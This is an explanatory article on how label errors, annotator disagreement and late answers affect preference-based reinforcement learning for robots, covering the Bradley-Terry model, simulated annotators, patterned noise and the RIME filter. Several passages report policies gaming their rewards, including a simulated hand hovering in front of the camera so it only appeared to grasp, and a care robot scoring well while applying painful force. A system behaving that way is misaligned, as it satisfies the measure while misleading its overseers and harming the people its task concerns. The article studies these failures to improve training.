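# Label noise, annotator disagreement and late answers in crowdsourced human feedback on robot behaviour

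## How does a robot learn from comparisons made by strangers?

Crowdsourced human feedback trains robots on the judgements of many people, most with no background in robotics, who watch recordings of a robot over the web. Usually, each person (an annotator) sees two short clips and says which is better. A learning algorithm turns the answers into a numerical measure of good behaviour, then trains the robot to score well on it. Researchers call this preference-based reinforcement learning or, more broadly, reinforcement learning from human feedback; a version for text helped to make ChatGPT. Annotators make mistakes, do not all want the same thing from a robot, and answer late or not at all. How much these problems harm the robot's training depends on how the algorithm learns.

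A policy is the rule a robot uses to choose its next action from its sensor readings. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error. The robot acts and receives a number called the reward after each step, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The algorithm has no other information about the task, so training does not push the robot towards anything the designer leaves out of the reward.

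### Why people judge instead of writing the reward

A video game's score can serve as the reward, but robot tasks seldom come with a score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a designer would have to compute the reward from sensor readings and has no obvious formula for doing so. Even a formula that looks reasonable can reward the wrong behaviour. A robot rewarded mainly for getting an object to the goal may learn to throw it there (*RDA*, 2026). A designer can instead reward only the finished task, but an untrained robot almost never finishes it and so has very little to learn from.

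Language models now write reward code, typically much better than people do, but the process still relies on trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which benchmarks such systems, describes a simulated care robot that scored well on the benchmark's reward for scratching a patient's itch. At one point the robot pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. On simulated humanoid tasks, scripted controllers that hopped along facing backwards or rocked in place earned about as much reward as trained policies. A person watching would reject the hopping at once but would find the scratching harder to judge, because force does not show on video.

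Still, people can often recognise behaviour that they could not specify. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. Writing a reward by hand took two hours and produced a clumsy flip. The robot learned a more graceful one from about 900 answers to the question "which of these two clips is closer to a backflip?", which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers gave those answers themselves, so the result is evidence that a robot can learn from comparisons, but not that it can learn from a crowd's comparisons. Demonstrating the backflip was hardly an option because people struggle to demonstrate anything on a machine with many joints and a body unlike their own.

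Christiano and colleagues found that people could say consistently which of two clips was better much more easily than they could give consistent scores, especially on robot control. Ratings also varied in a small study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026). Its eight participants often gave different ratings to pieces of robot behaviour that earned nearly the same reward on the benchmark, although some of that spread may reflect different tastes in movement. Even when Christiano and colleagues replaced the human with a program that reported exact scores, a model trained to predict those scores did much worse on the robot tasks than one trained on comparisons. They attributed this to the scale of the rewards, which varies a great deal and makes the scores hard to fit.

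### From answers to rewards

The standard link between answers and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which works much like Elo ratings in chess. Take two clips, A and B. Each is a segment, a short sequence of states and actions. A reward model, usually a neural network, assigns a reward to every step, and adding these up gives a total for each segment, R(A) and R(B). Write d for the gap R(A) − R(B). The Bradley-Terry assumption is that an annotator picks A with probability

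P = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

If the two totals are equal, the annotator has a 50% chance of picking A. That chance rises to about 88% if A's total is higher by 2, and to over 99% if it is higher by 5. Adding the same constant to both totals doesn't change these probabilities, so implementations usually rescale the learned rewards before training a policy on them.

Training runs the formula in reverse. The answers are known and the rewards are not, so the algorithm searches for rewards that make the recorded answers likely. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

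loss = −y log P − (1 − y) log(1 − P)

Here the label y is 1 if the annotator chose A, 0 if the annotator chose B, and one half for a tie. If the model currently puts the gap at 2, a label in favour of A gives a loss of 0.13 and a label in favour of B gives a loss of 2.13. Each label moves the estimated gap in proportion to the difference between P and y, which is 0.12 for the expected answer and 0.88 for the surprising one, about seven times as large. The larger change is sensible if the surprising answer is right, but it also means that an annotator who hits the wrong key distorts the estimate most when the correct answer was most obvious.

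Some inconsistency in the answers is still useful to the model. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that perfectly reliable answers would reveal only the ranking of the segments, whereas the frequency of "wrong" answers shows how far apart they are. This works only if people err more often on close pairs than on clear ones, at the rate the formula predicts.

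### Act, ask, fit

Before 2017, several groups had built systems that learned from comparisons, mostly on small problems with hand-designed features. Crowds had also judged robots. In *PlanIt* (Jain, Das and colleagues, 2014), web users marked stretches of short videos as good, bad or neutral. The videos covered 2,500 paths of a simulated robot through 122 bedrooms and living rooms. A real PR2 robot then used the learned preferences to avoid blocking a person's view of the television. The users rated clips one at a time, and their labels were used to tune a hand-built model with 30 parameters.

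Christiano and colleagues brought comparisons to deep neural networks, and most later work starts from their design. It consists of three processes that run at the same time:

1. Act. The policy controls the robot, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the reward model currently predicts.
2. Ask. The system cuts pairs of segments out of the recent behaviour and sends them to a person.
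3. Fit. The reward model trains on all the labels collected so far, and its updated version goes back to the first process.

None of the processes waits for another, so the robot keeps practising while a question sits unanswered. Kaufmann and colleagues regard this as key to making the approach practical, since a policy may need thousands of hours of simulated experience, more than anyone could sit through. The drawback is that the reward model changes while the policy is learning from it, so the policy has a moving target.

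The system chooses which pairs to ask people about by training three reward models on different random samples of the labels, drawing ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, and keeping those on which the models differ most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. The timing of the questions mattered more. The researchers collected a quarter of the comparisons at the start, from an untrained policy, and the rest during training at a falling rate. When they asked all the questions at the start, the reward model learned only part of the task. In the video game Pong, an agent trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and its rallies could go on forever.

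Christiano and colleagues used contractors who had no knowledge of the algorithm and gave them one or two sentences of instruction per task. For Hopper, the one-legged robot, annotators were to favour the clip in which its centre moved further to the right, or the one in which its centre was higher if the two were about level. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and an average answer took three to five. At that speed, the 700 human comparisons used for each simulated robot task take less than an hour. Annotators could also declare a tie, or they could click "can't tell", and the system discarded the comparisons marked "can't tell".

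The designers did not expect the contractors to be reliable. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap grows, whereas a real person sometimes looks away or presses the wrong arrow key however obvious the answer is. They therefore assumed that on 10% of comparisons the annotator answers at random. A random answer favours A half the time, so the predicted probability becomes

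0.9 × P + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.9P + 0.05

Half of the random answers are right by chance, so the assumption amounts to a flip rate of 5%, the share of labels that are the reverse of what the annotator would otherwise have said. The correction mainly limits how much any one bad label can affect training. The open-source library `imitation` includes the same correction with an adjustable noise level.

| Reward gap in favour of A | Chance of choosing A, plain model | Chance of choosing A, with 10% random answers | Loss if the label says B, plain model | Loss if the label says B, with 10% random answers |
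|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 88% | 84% | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.4% | 5.01 | 2.88 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95.0% | 10.00 | 2.99 |

In the plain model, the loss from a contradictory label grows without limit as the gap widens. With the correction, it levels off at about 3, and beyond that point the label hardly changes the reward model, so it is in effect discounted as a slip. But the 10% is a guess, applied equally to every annotator and every question. It fits a crowd whose members are all equally careless at random moments, but not one in which a few people never look at the clips or everybody misreads the same kind of clip.

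### How real labels compared with synthetic ones

To measure how much human imperfection hurt learning, Christiano and colleagues trained the same system on synthetic labels from a program that always chose the segment with the higher benchmark reward. Later studies often build errors into their simulated annotators. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. But on Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels did clearly better, apparently because the instructions told contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn to walk.

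These results are encouraging for a crowd of strangers, but they rest on little data. Each result from human labels comes from a single training run, while those from synthetic labels are averages of five. On two of the eight tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, one of the researchers did the labelling because time was short. The contractors were also judging simple bodies using written rules about what to look for, so they had few chances to disagree about what the robot should do.

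The Atari video games in the same paper were harder. People answered 5,500 questions per game, and their labels often did only as well as a set of synthetic labels 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible causes: contractors made errors, different contractors labelling the same run were inconsistent with each other, and they worked at an uneven pace, which concentrated labels on a narrow range of situations. The researchers did not test how much each cause contributed. Uneven pace affected at least one of the robot tasks, Hopper, where progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the labelling schedule.

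Comparisons have since spread well beyond this design, though large collections of human answers about robots remain scarce. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a general-purpose reward model on more than a million recordings, using a cross-entropy loss on pairs. Because human preference labels for robot behaviour are limited, it generates the pairs automatically, for instance by setting an expert's demonstration against a failed attempt or a clip against a partly rewound copy of itself. When *PAWS* (2026) tested its method with real people, ten annotators each answered 50 comparisons on each of two simulated tasks, giving 1,000 answers in all. Robotics laboratories also use comparisons to rank finished policies, again in modest numbers. RoboArena, a network of seven universities described in *RoboColosseum* (2026), gathered 612 comparisons.

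### Error, disagreement and delay

Suppose ten annotators compare the same two clips and seven prefer A. In the Bradley-Terry model, a split vote can only mean that the clips are similar in quality, and the fitted reward gap is about 0.85. That may be correct, but the same votes could arise in two other ways, and the right response differs in each case. A may be far better, with three annotators having answered carelessly. Or seven annotators may want a fast robot and three a gentle one, in which case all ten answered correctly.

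Error, or label noise, means that an annotator's answer differs from what the same person would have said on careful inspection. Taking a majority vote over more answers to the same question corrects random errors, but not errors caused by what the clip shows. OpenAI saw this with a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Any number of careful viewers could have approved that clip, so the researchers had to change the picture by adding thick white lines that made depth visible.

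Disagreement in the stricter sense remains even after every annotator has looked carefully. It is greater when annotators judge how the robot did the job than when they judge whether it did the job. When two of the researchers behind *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* rated the same clips, their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether the task was complete and 0.54 on whether the movement looked natural. With this kind of disagreement, a majority vote adopts the larger group's preferences and discards the rest, rather than recovering a hidden truth. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore treat differences in annotators' reliability and differences in their underlying rewards as separate problems, with separate methods for each.

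The policy keeps changing while a question waits, so even an accurate label may describe behaviour that the robot gave up an hour ago. An uneven flow of answers also skews what the reward model learns about. A contractor who answers 300 questions in one sitting covers one stage of training in detail and leaves the next without labels. The harm depends partly on how the feedback is used, since some later methods use it only to guide exploration, not as the robot's objective. In the 2017 experiments, contractors sometimes had to wait too. They signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet and were told in their instructions that the server would occasionally run out of clips to show.

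## How are crowd judgements wrong, and what do the errors do to learning?

Nobody can observe label noise directly, because no record exists of what an annotator would have answered after a more careful look. Most researchers therefore replace the annotator with a program that labels behaviour using the benchmark's reward, with deliberate errors added. They can then count the wrong labels and measure how much these harm the robot's learning, but the results are only as realistic as the programmed errors.

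### Simulated annotators

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, wrote the set of simulated annotators that many later studies use. The program receives two segments of H steps each and goes through four steps:

1. Skip. If both segments earn less than a threshold, the program gives no answer and the system discards the comparison.
2. Tie. If the two totals differ by less than a threshold, the program declares a tie.
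3. Choose. Otherwise it picks A with a probability P that depends on the gap between the segments.
4. Slip. With probability ε, it reverses its choice.

The formula for the third step is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(S(A) − S(B)))), where S = Σ γ^(H−t) r_t

Here r_t is the benchmark's reward at step t, and S is a segment's discounted total. The rationality constant β sets how random the choice is. At β = 0 the program picks either segment with equal probability, and as β grows it comes closer to always picking the one with the higher total. With β = 1 and γ = 1 it follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The discount γ represents memory by giving earlier steps less weight. At γ = 0.9, in a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about two-thirds of the weight, and the first step counts for less than 1% as much as the last.

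Lee and colleagues started from a perfect annotator and introduced one fault at a time. They tested two learners, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on two walking tasks and two simulated robot-arm tasks, with ten runs of each. PrefPPO closely follows the 2017 design by Christiano and colleagues. PEBBLE lets the robot explore by itself before anyone answers a question, and it rescores all the robot's stored experience whenever the reward model changes.

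Both learners did fairly well when every label was correct, including when the annotator skipped hopeless pairs or declared ties. Both often did badly when the annotator reversed a tenth of the labels or chose with β = 1. On Quadruped, a four-legged walker, skipping and ties worked better than a perfect choice on every pair, probably because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips pushes the reward model towards a difference that hardly exists. Lee and colleagues did not single out short memory as harmful or harmless.

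The poor results at β = 1 are surprising because the learner's assumption about errors is true for this annotator. The likelier cause is a shortage of labels. β is also hard to compare across tasks because it multiplies the raw reward gap, so a task whose rewards are ten times larger produces far fewer errors at the same β.

Lee and colleagues softened the labels by entering each choice as 0.95 instead of 1. This helped very little on Walker, a two-legged robot, with 500 comparisons and 10% mistakes. Their scheme remains a standard test. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) applies it at two strengths, which alter 16% and 28% of the labels.

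### How often people contradict the benchmark

Few error rates have been measured for real people judging robots, and they depend on what counts as an error. Usually, a label counts as wrong if the annotator preferred the segment with the lower total benchmark reward.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined two public sets of human labels for Adroit Pen, a task in which a simulated hand turns a pen to a target position. The labels contradicted the benchmark reward in 60% of cases in pen-human and 55% in pen-cloned. Random labelling would have given about 50%. Each set contains only 100 comparisons, according to *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), so both figures have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The 55% is therefore consistent with random labelling, and the 60% is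 only just outside that range.

To test how such rates affect learning, Yang and colleagues randomly flipped labels on four Quadruped tasks where a program had supplied the answers. Up to a flip rate of 20%, their method got worse only gradually and still outperformed the alternatives. As the rate approached 50%, all the tested methods did worse and theirs lost much of its lead. They conclude that the quality of the human labels is the main limit on their method's performance on Adroit Pen.

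That experiment measures what happens when half the labels are random, so it can't show that the pen labels are random. Policies trained on the pen labels did quite well. The new method scored 70 on pen-human and 89 on pen-cloned, while the weakest method in the comparison scored 5 and 14. If 60% of the labels had been backwards, a method that treated them as correct should have learned to do the opposite of the task. But the scores don't prove that the labels were informative, because training on this task also pushed the policy to imitate the recorded behaviour.

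A human label can be correct even when it contradicts the benchmark. *Preference Transformer* (2023), which introduced the pen labels, gives an example from AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze. The human annotator considered the robot's direction and chose correctly, while the scripted annotator, which only compares rewards, got it wrong. Humans and scripts disagreed often on every task in the paper, and the paper warns that tests with scripted annotators can mislead.

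However, the experts who supplied these labels had set criteria to follow, and *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) describes those criteria as close to the benchmark rewards. On Hopper, for instance, both favour speed and stability. If the same is true of the pen task, many of the contradictions are mistakes by the experts. Nobody has measured how much of the 60% comes from the experts and how much from the benchmark.

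Some people agreed with the benchmark much more often on a simpler task. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) asked four people to train Reacher, a simulated arm that has to move to a target, by answering 48 comparisons per policy. Learning went well when at least 75% of a person's labels agreed with the benchmark reward, and declined below that. With 48 answers, each person's agreement rate is uncertain by about 12 percentage points. All four participants knew something about robot learning, so a crowd may well do worse.

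Much of the difficulty came from how the system chose its questions. Like Christiano and colleagues' system, it asked people to compare pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed. The two clips often looked identical to them, and sometimes differed only slightly in the robot's joint positions. Hejna and Sadigh responded by letting people skip questions and by adding more randomly chosen pairs.

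Robotics papers also borrow error rates from research on language models. Rajaram and colleagues treat error rates of 5% to 38% as realistic and cite a 25% rate of disagreement between annotators. But a disagreement rate is different from an error rate. Suppose every comparison has one right answer and two annotators each independently get it wrong with probability ε. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2ε(1 − ε). A disagreement rate of 25% then corresponds to an error rate of about 15%, or less if some of the disagreement comes from annotators having different aims.

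### What random flips do

Suppose that a careful annotator would pick A with probability P, and that every label has the same chance ε of coming out reversed. The recorded label favours A in two cases: the annotator meant A and no flip occurred, or the annotator meant B and a flip did occur. The probability of a label for A is therefore

Q = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = (1 − 2ε)P + ε

When ε is below 0.5, Q is above 50% exactly when P is, so the better segment still gets most of the labels and the order of the segments doesn't change. At ε = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 the order reverses.

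The fitted reward gaps shrink, however. In the Bradley-Terry model, a pair with P = 0.95 has a reward gap of 2.94. With ε = 0.2, only 77% of the labels favour A, and a reward model fitted to them without correcting for the errors gives a gap of 1.21. Even if a careful annotator would never pick B, at most 80% of the labels can favour A, so the fitted gap cannot exceed 1.39.

This limit exists because a wrong label changes the reward model more than a right one does. Rajaram and colleagues show that the effect is larger by a factor of exp(d), where d is the current gap. At a gap of 1.39 the factor is 4, so one wrong label cancels four right ones. A flip rate of 20% gives four right labels for each wrong one, so the gap stops growing at that point.

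Flipped labels shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. Shrinking every gap by the same factor would not affect the robot, since multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does not change which behaviour earns the most. If three segments have true totals of 0, 3 and 6 and 20% of labels are flipped, the labels imply a gap of 1.22 between neighbouring segments but only 1.38 between the first and the last, although the larger gap should equal the sum of the two smaller ones. No set of rewards fits all three gaps, so the model can only approximate them. A robot that adds up these rewards over a long task may then undervalue a large improvement relative to several small ones.

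Someone who knows ε can reverse the calculation with P = (Q − ε) / (1 − 2ε). The 2017 system did this for a flip rate of 5% by assuming that 10% of answers were random. The correction removes the bias but doesn't restore the lost information. Suppose a careful annotator would pick A 55% of the time. Distinguishing that from a coin toss by two standard errors takes about 400 labels. With a flip rate of 30%, the share of labels for A falls to 52%, and the same test takes about 2,500 labels.

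Flipping labels with probability ε multiplies the margin over 50% by (1 − 2ε). The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so for near-tied pairs each label carries only (1 − 2ε)² times as much information as a clean one.

| Flip rate ε | Labels for A when P = 95% | Fitted gap (true gap 2.94) | Largest possible fitted gap | Labels needed for a near-tied pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
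| 0 | 95% | 2.94 | no limit | 1× |
| 0.1 | 86% | 1.82 | 2.20 | 1.6× |
| 0.2 | 77% | 1.21 | 1.39 | 2.8× |
| 0.3 | 68% | 0.75 | 0.85 | 6.25× |
| 0.4 | 59% | 0.36 | 0.41 | 25× |

By this rule, 1,000 labels with 40% flips are about as informative as 40 clean ones. The loss of precision is even larger for clear pairs. At P = 0.95 and ε = 0.2, it takes about ten times as many labels to measure the size of the gap equally well, although a few labels are still enough to tell which segment is better.

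Experiments roughly follow the same pattern. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained PEBBLE on simulated labels with random flips. On Cheetah Run, where a two-legged robot has to run fast, the average return was 635 with 10% of labels flipped, 584 with 20%, 466 with 30% and 234 with 40%. On Walker, the returns were 864, 563, 535 and 127. The largest drop on both tasks came between 30% and 40%.

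A policy can also score well when label noise has damaged its reward model. Rajaram and colleagues randomly flipped some real human labels, on top of any errors the annotators had already made, and then trained policies offline, on a fixed set of recordings. On one Walker dataset that included expert behaviour, the Preference Transformer method scored 110 with no added flips and 109 with 20%. Over the same range, the correlation between its learned reward and the benchmark reward fell from 0.50 to 0.11. At 40% the correlation was slightly negative, yet the policy still scored 94. Apparently, a policy trained on good recordings can score well even when the learned reward is mostly wrong. On a Hopper dataset of weaker behaviour, the scores were erratic, at 74 with no added flips, 86 with 10%, 50 with 20% and 59 with 40%.

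### Errors with a pattern

Random flips matter less as data grows because most labels for every kind of pair are still correct. Structured errors can leave some kinds of pair with mostly wrong labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong. If the errors are random, about 90% of the labels for each kind of pair are still correct. But if all 100 errors are on clips in which the gripper hides the object, the reward model learns the wrong answer for those clips. Collecting 10,000 labels would produce 1,000 such errors and make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

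Li and colleagues express this by replacing the constant ε with a flip rate N(A, B) that depends on the pair. The formula is otherwise the same:

Q = (1 − 2N)P + N

Where N is above one half, a learner trained on the labels learns the reverse of the true order. Where N is high but below one half, it can still learn the right order, but a pair with a clear difference looks like a close one. A learner that corrects for the average flip rate corrects too much on some pairs and too little on others.

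They call such errors feature-dependent noise and built several versions of it:

- Similarity. The simulated annotator errs more often when the two clips are alike. One version compares the recorded states directly, and another compares compressed summaries made by a neural network.
- Magnitude. Errors depend on how much the clips differ in the force at the robot's joints, since large forces can make a movement look unstable. For the robot arm, the measure is how far the gripper moves.
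- Margin. Errors fall on the pairs that the current reward model rates as nearly equal, so they move as the model changes.
- Hybrid. Errors fall on pairs that score highly on the margin measure combined with one of the others.
- Adversarial. Errors fall where a filter for wrong labels is least likely to notice them.

The tests covered three locomotion tasks (Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped) and three robot-arm tasks (hammering, sweeping an object into place and pressing a button), with 10% to 40% of the labels wrong and five runs per setting. The main learner was RIME, a 2024 method designed to detect and repair wrong labels. Li and colleagues compared it with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which have no such filter.

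When 10% of labels were wrong, RIME's average return was lower under patterned errors than under random ones in 20 of 24 locomotion comparisons and all 15 arm comparisons. At 20%, it was lower in 11 of 24 and 8 of 15, so there was hardly any difference overall. At 30% and 40%, patterned errors were again worse in most comparisons. The table gives average returns on Cheetah Run, with RIME first and PEBBLE second.

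| Where the wrong labels fall | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 652 / 635 | 555 / 584 | 473 / 466 | 309 / 234 |
| Similar clips | 585 / 435 | 568 / 539 | 381 / 399 | 270 / 231 |
| Clips with different joint forces | 642 / 600 | 594 / 534 | 440 / 307 | 114 / 135 |
| Pairs the reward model rates nearly equal | 550 / 673 | 455 / 488 | 182 / 322 | 2 / 188 |
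| Similarity and margin combined | 562 / 672 | 508 / 634 | 295 / 514 | 0 / 280 |

RIME was designed for random errors, and on those it performed about as well as PEBBLE at error rates up to 30% and better at 40%. In the last two rows, it did worse than PEBBLE at every error rate. With 40% wrong labels in the last row, RIME learned nothing, while PEBBLE reached 280 without any filter. RIME's filter looks for labels that clash with the reward model's predictions. When the model rates two clips as nearly equal, a wrong label clashes hardly more than a right one, so the filter can barely distinguish them.

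RIME did worst on Cheetah. By the average returns that Li and colleagues report, at least one unfiltered learner beat RIME in 26 of the 32 settings on Cheetah, 16 of 32 on Walker and 9 of 32 on Quadruped. Their text gives higher shares (94%, 63% and 56%), apparently from a different count.

These results deserve some caution. Five runs are few for returns that vary this much. With 10% margin errors on Cheetah, for example, RIME averaged 550 with a standard deviation of 222. Li and colleagues compared all the patterned errors in a given setting with the same random-flip baseline, so if that baseline scored high by chance, every patterned error would look worse. They also tuned the combination of magnitude and margin separately for each setting, which made them more likely to find a harmful one. They leave the question of how often non-experts make these kinds of errors to future work.

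Patterned errors can do less harm than random ones. On Walker, RIME coped better with magnitude errors than with random flips at every error rate, perhaps because errors that all involve large forces are easier to recognise. Errors on similar clips should also do little harm if similar clips earn similar rewards, since the model then reverses only a small difference in reward. On Walker, with 40% of labels wrong, RIME's return was 360 when errors were more likely on similar clips and 120 when they were random. In the hammering task, however, the same kind of error cut the return from 4,058 to 1,378 with only 10% of labels wrong. This may be because a small difference in position decides whether the hammer hits the nail.

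Li and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that reads images and text, judge pairs of pictures of a pole balancing on a cart. The smallest version was wrong 46% of the time, mostly on pairs that looked nearly the same. The policy trained on its labels still did well, with a return of −201, whereas a policy trained on labels flipped at random at the same rate had a return of −2,237. In a harder task, where a robot arm had to move a ball into a goal, error rates ranged from 30% to 46% depending on the size of the model, and no policy succeeded. Some of those errors occurred because the goal almost hid the ball, which would also be a problem for human viewers.

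Structured error is also easier to deal with when its structure is known. In tests on Walker, Li and colleagues used the fact that errors were concentrated on similar clips. They left out a share of the pairs equal to the known share of wrong labels, starting with the most similar. This consistently beat RIME alone. When the share was unknown, training on only the least similar half of the pairs still helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. With a real crowd, someone would first have to find out which clips people misjudge.

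### How an error changes the next question

When a policy trains on fixed recordings, a wrong label distorts the reward model, but the recordings stay the same. In online learning, the robot's own behaviour supplies the next clips, so an error can spread:

1. A wrong label raises the reward for some unwanted behaviour.
2. The policy practises that behaviour because it now pays.
3. The next clips show more of it and fewer of the alternatives.
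4. Annotators compare variations on the same unwanted behaviour, and their answers reveal little about anything better.

The loop can also correct errors if annotators can see that the behaviour is wrong, because they get more chances to reject it as its share of the clips grows. This is one advantage of asking questions throughout training instead of only at the start. But if the fault isn't visible in the clips, as when OpenAI's simulated hand only appeared to grasp an object, annotators give the behaviour more approval every round. Random errors are therefore more likely to fade over time than structured ones, which can grow.

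Tasks with several stages are especially vulnerable to labelling errors. Hejna and Sadigh point out that people can judge where a robot moves a block only after it has learned to grasp the block. Wrong labels for the grasp therefore delay every useful label for the movement.

The way a system chooses its questions can make errors more frequent. On Quadruped, Lee and colleagues found that choosing the pairs that the reward model was least certain about worked better than choosing random pairs, even though more of the answers were ties. Their simulated annotator recognises every tie. Hejna and Sadigh's participants often could not tell such pairs apart. Crowd workers who cannot tell may guess, so a selection rule that performs best with simulated annotators could lead to the most errors from real ones.

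Some learners can spread the effects of a wrong label. SURF supplements a small set of human labels by having its reward model label more pairs, then trains on both. In Li and colleagues' tests on Cheetah, it often did worst of the four learners. With 10% of labels flipped at random, its average return was 396, compared with 635 for PEBBLE. They suggest that SURF amplifies errors by copying them into the new labels. PEBBLE has a milder effect of the same kind because it rescores old experience. A wrong label can change the reward for everything the robot has done so far, but a later correction also reaches all of that experience.

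## Can a learner spot and discard bad comparisons?

A wrong label usually conflicts with many right ones. If hundreds of comparisons have taught a reward model that a walking robot should stay upright, one new label in favour of a robot lying on its back is probably a mistake. Several methods use such conflicts to find wrong labels without knowing who gave each label.

These methods for spotting bad comparisons rely on an observation from other uses of neural networks. A network first learns patterns that hold across many examples and only later memorises the exceptions. Until then, correct labels tend to have a low loss and wrong ones a high loss. Filtering by loss works if most labels are correct and the errors are scattered, because a network can also learn errors early if they follow a pattern.

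### RIME: keep, ignore or flip

Later methods often measure themselves against the filter that Cheng, Xiong and colleagues presented in *RIME* (2024). RIME runs on top of PEBBLE and sorts all the stored labels each time it updates the reward model:

1. Measure. The surprise of a label is D = −ln p, where p is the probability that the reward model currently gives to the recorded choice. For a clear choice, this is the same as the cross-entropy loss.
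2. Keep. If D is below a lower threshold, the label goes into training unchanged.
3. Flip. If D is above 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, RIME reverses the label and trains on the reversed version. At that point, the model gives the recorded choice a chance of less than 1 in 1,000.
4. Ignore. Labels in between play no part in this update. They stay in storage, and RIME examines them again next time.

The derivation of the lower threshold assumes that the loss on correct labels never exceeds ρ. The model then gives every right answer a probability of at least exp(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − exp(−ρ) for the wrong answer. A wrong label therefore has a surprise of at least −ln(1 − exp(−ρ)), which is close to −ln ρ + ρ/2 when ρ is small. If ρ is 0.1, correct labels have a surprise of at most 0.1 and wrong ones at least 2.35, so they are easy to separate. The two ranges meet at ρ = 0.69 and overlap at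 higher values.

RIME doesn't know which labels are correct, so it sets ρ to the largest surprise among the labels it trained on last time. It also adds some tolerance:

lower threshold = −ln ρ + ρ/2 + βs

Here s is the standard deviation of the surprise across labels, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training. The extra term is there because even correct labels can be surprising on the unfamiliar clips a robot produces as its behaviour keeps changing.

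In this example, A is better but the annotator pressed the key for B. For simplicity, ρ stays at 0.8 and s at 0.35. The threshold then falls from 1.67 to 0.97, where it settled in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on Walker.

| Stage of training | Reward gap in favour of A | Model's probability for B | Surprise of the label | Lower threshold | What RIME does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 27% | 1.31 | 1.67 | Keeps the label |
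| Middle | 2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.97 | Ignores it |
| Late | 8 | 0.03% | 8.00 | 0.97 | Flips it to A |

The wrong label does a little damage at first, then none, and finally counts as evidence for A. A gap of 8 requires an average difference of only 0.16 per step, since each clip has 50 steps with rewards between −1 and 1.

Spotting bad comparisons this way requires a reasonable reward model, which doesn't exist at the start. RIME therefore adds a warm start. During PEBBLE's initial exploration, the robot earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already seen. RIME trains the reward model to predict this novelty reward, so that it doesn't begin with random weights. It also keeps the network that estimates long-term reward, which PEBBLE resets. Without these steps, the robot loses much of what it learned while exploring as soon as training switches to labels.

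Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on three locomotion tasks and three robot-arm tasks, using simulated annotators and flipping up to 30% of labels at random. RIME beat PEBBLE on five tasks and tied on Cheetah when results were averaged over the error rates. The table shows results with 30% wrong labels, and includes a simpler rule that drops up to 30% of the labels, starting with those with the highest loss.

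| Method | Walker (return) | Quadruped (return) | Button Press (success) | Hammer (success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, no defence | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| PEBBLE, dropping high-loss labels | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

The simple rule achieves most of the gain on Quadruped and Button Press, although it had the advantage of a limit that matched the true error rate. PEBBLE's score on Quadruped may be too low, since an appendix lists 165 when PEBBLE has as many labels as RIME. On Walker, the warm start alone raised PEBBLE's return from 431 to 483, and the two thresholds alone raised it to 457. Together they raised it to 741.

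Filtering also requires enough labels that some can be discarded. For Hammer at this error rate, Cheng and colleagues used 80,000 comparisons, which would take one person about 90 hours to label at four seconds each. With 20,000 comparisons, RIME succeeded 2% of the time and PEBBLE 16%.

RIME has also been tested with real people, five students from unrelated subjects who had no knowledge of robotics. They judged clips of Hopper learning to do backflips, knowing only the goal. Each student labelled clips from a robot trained with RIME and another trained with PEBBLE, in shuffled order and without knowing which was which. With 100 comparisons, the robot trained with RIME did several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed the one trained with PEBBLE.

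Nearly 40% of the students' labels contradicted a reward that experts had written for the backflip. In simulation, RIME performed poorly at that error rate. On Walker, its return with 1,000 labels was 498 when 40% were randomly flipped and 164 when 45% were, and using 10,000 labels raised these only to 555 and 313. The tasks differ, but success with 100 human labels suggests that many of the contradictions did little harm. The clips may have been nearly equal, or the students' judgements of backflips may have been more accurate than the written reward. Each robot learned from a single student, so the experiment shows that RIME can learn from a non-expert's labels, but it did not test labels from a crowd.

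### Three reward models and a few demonstrations

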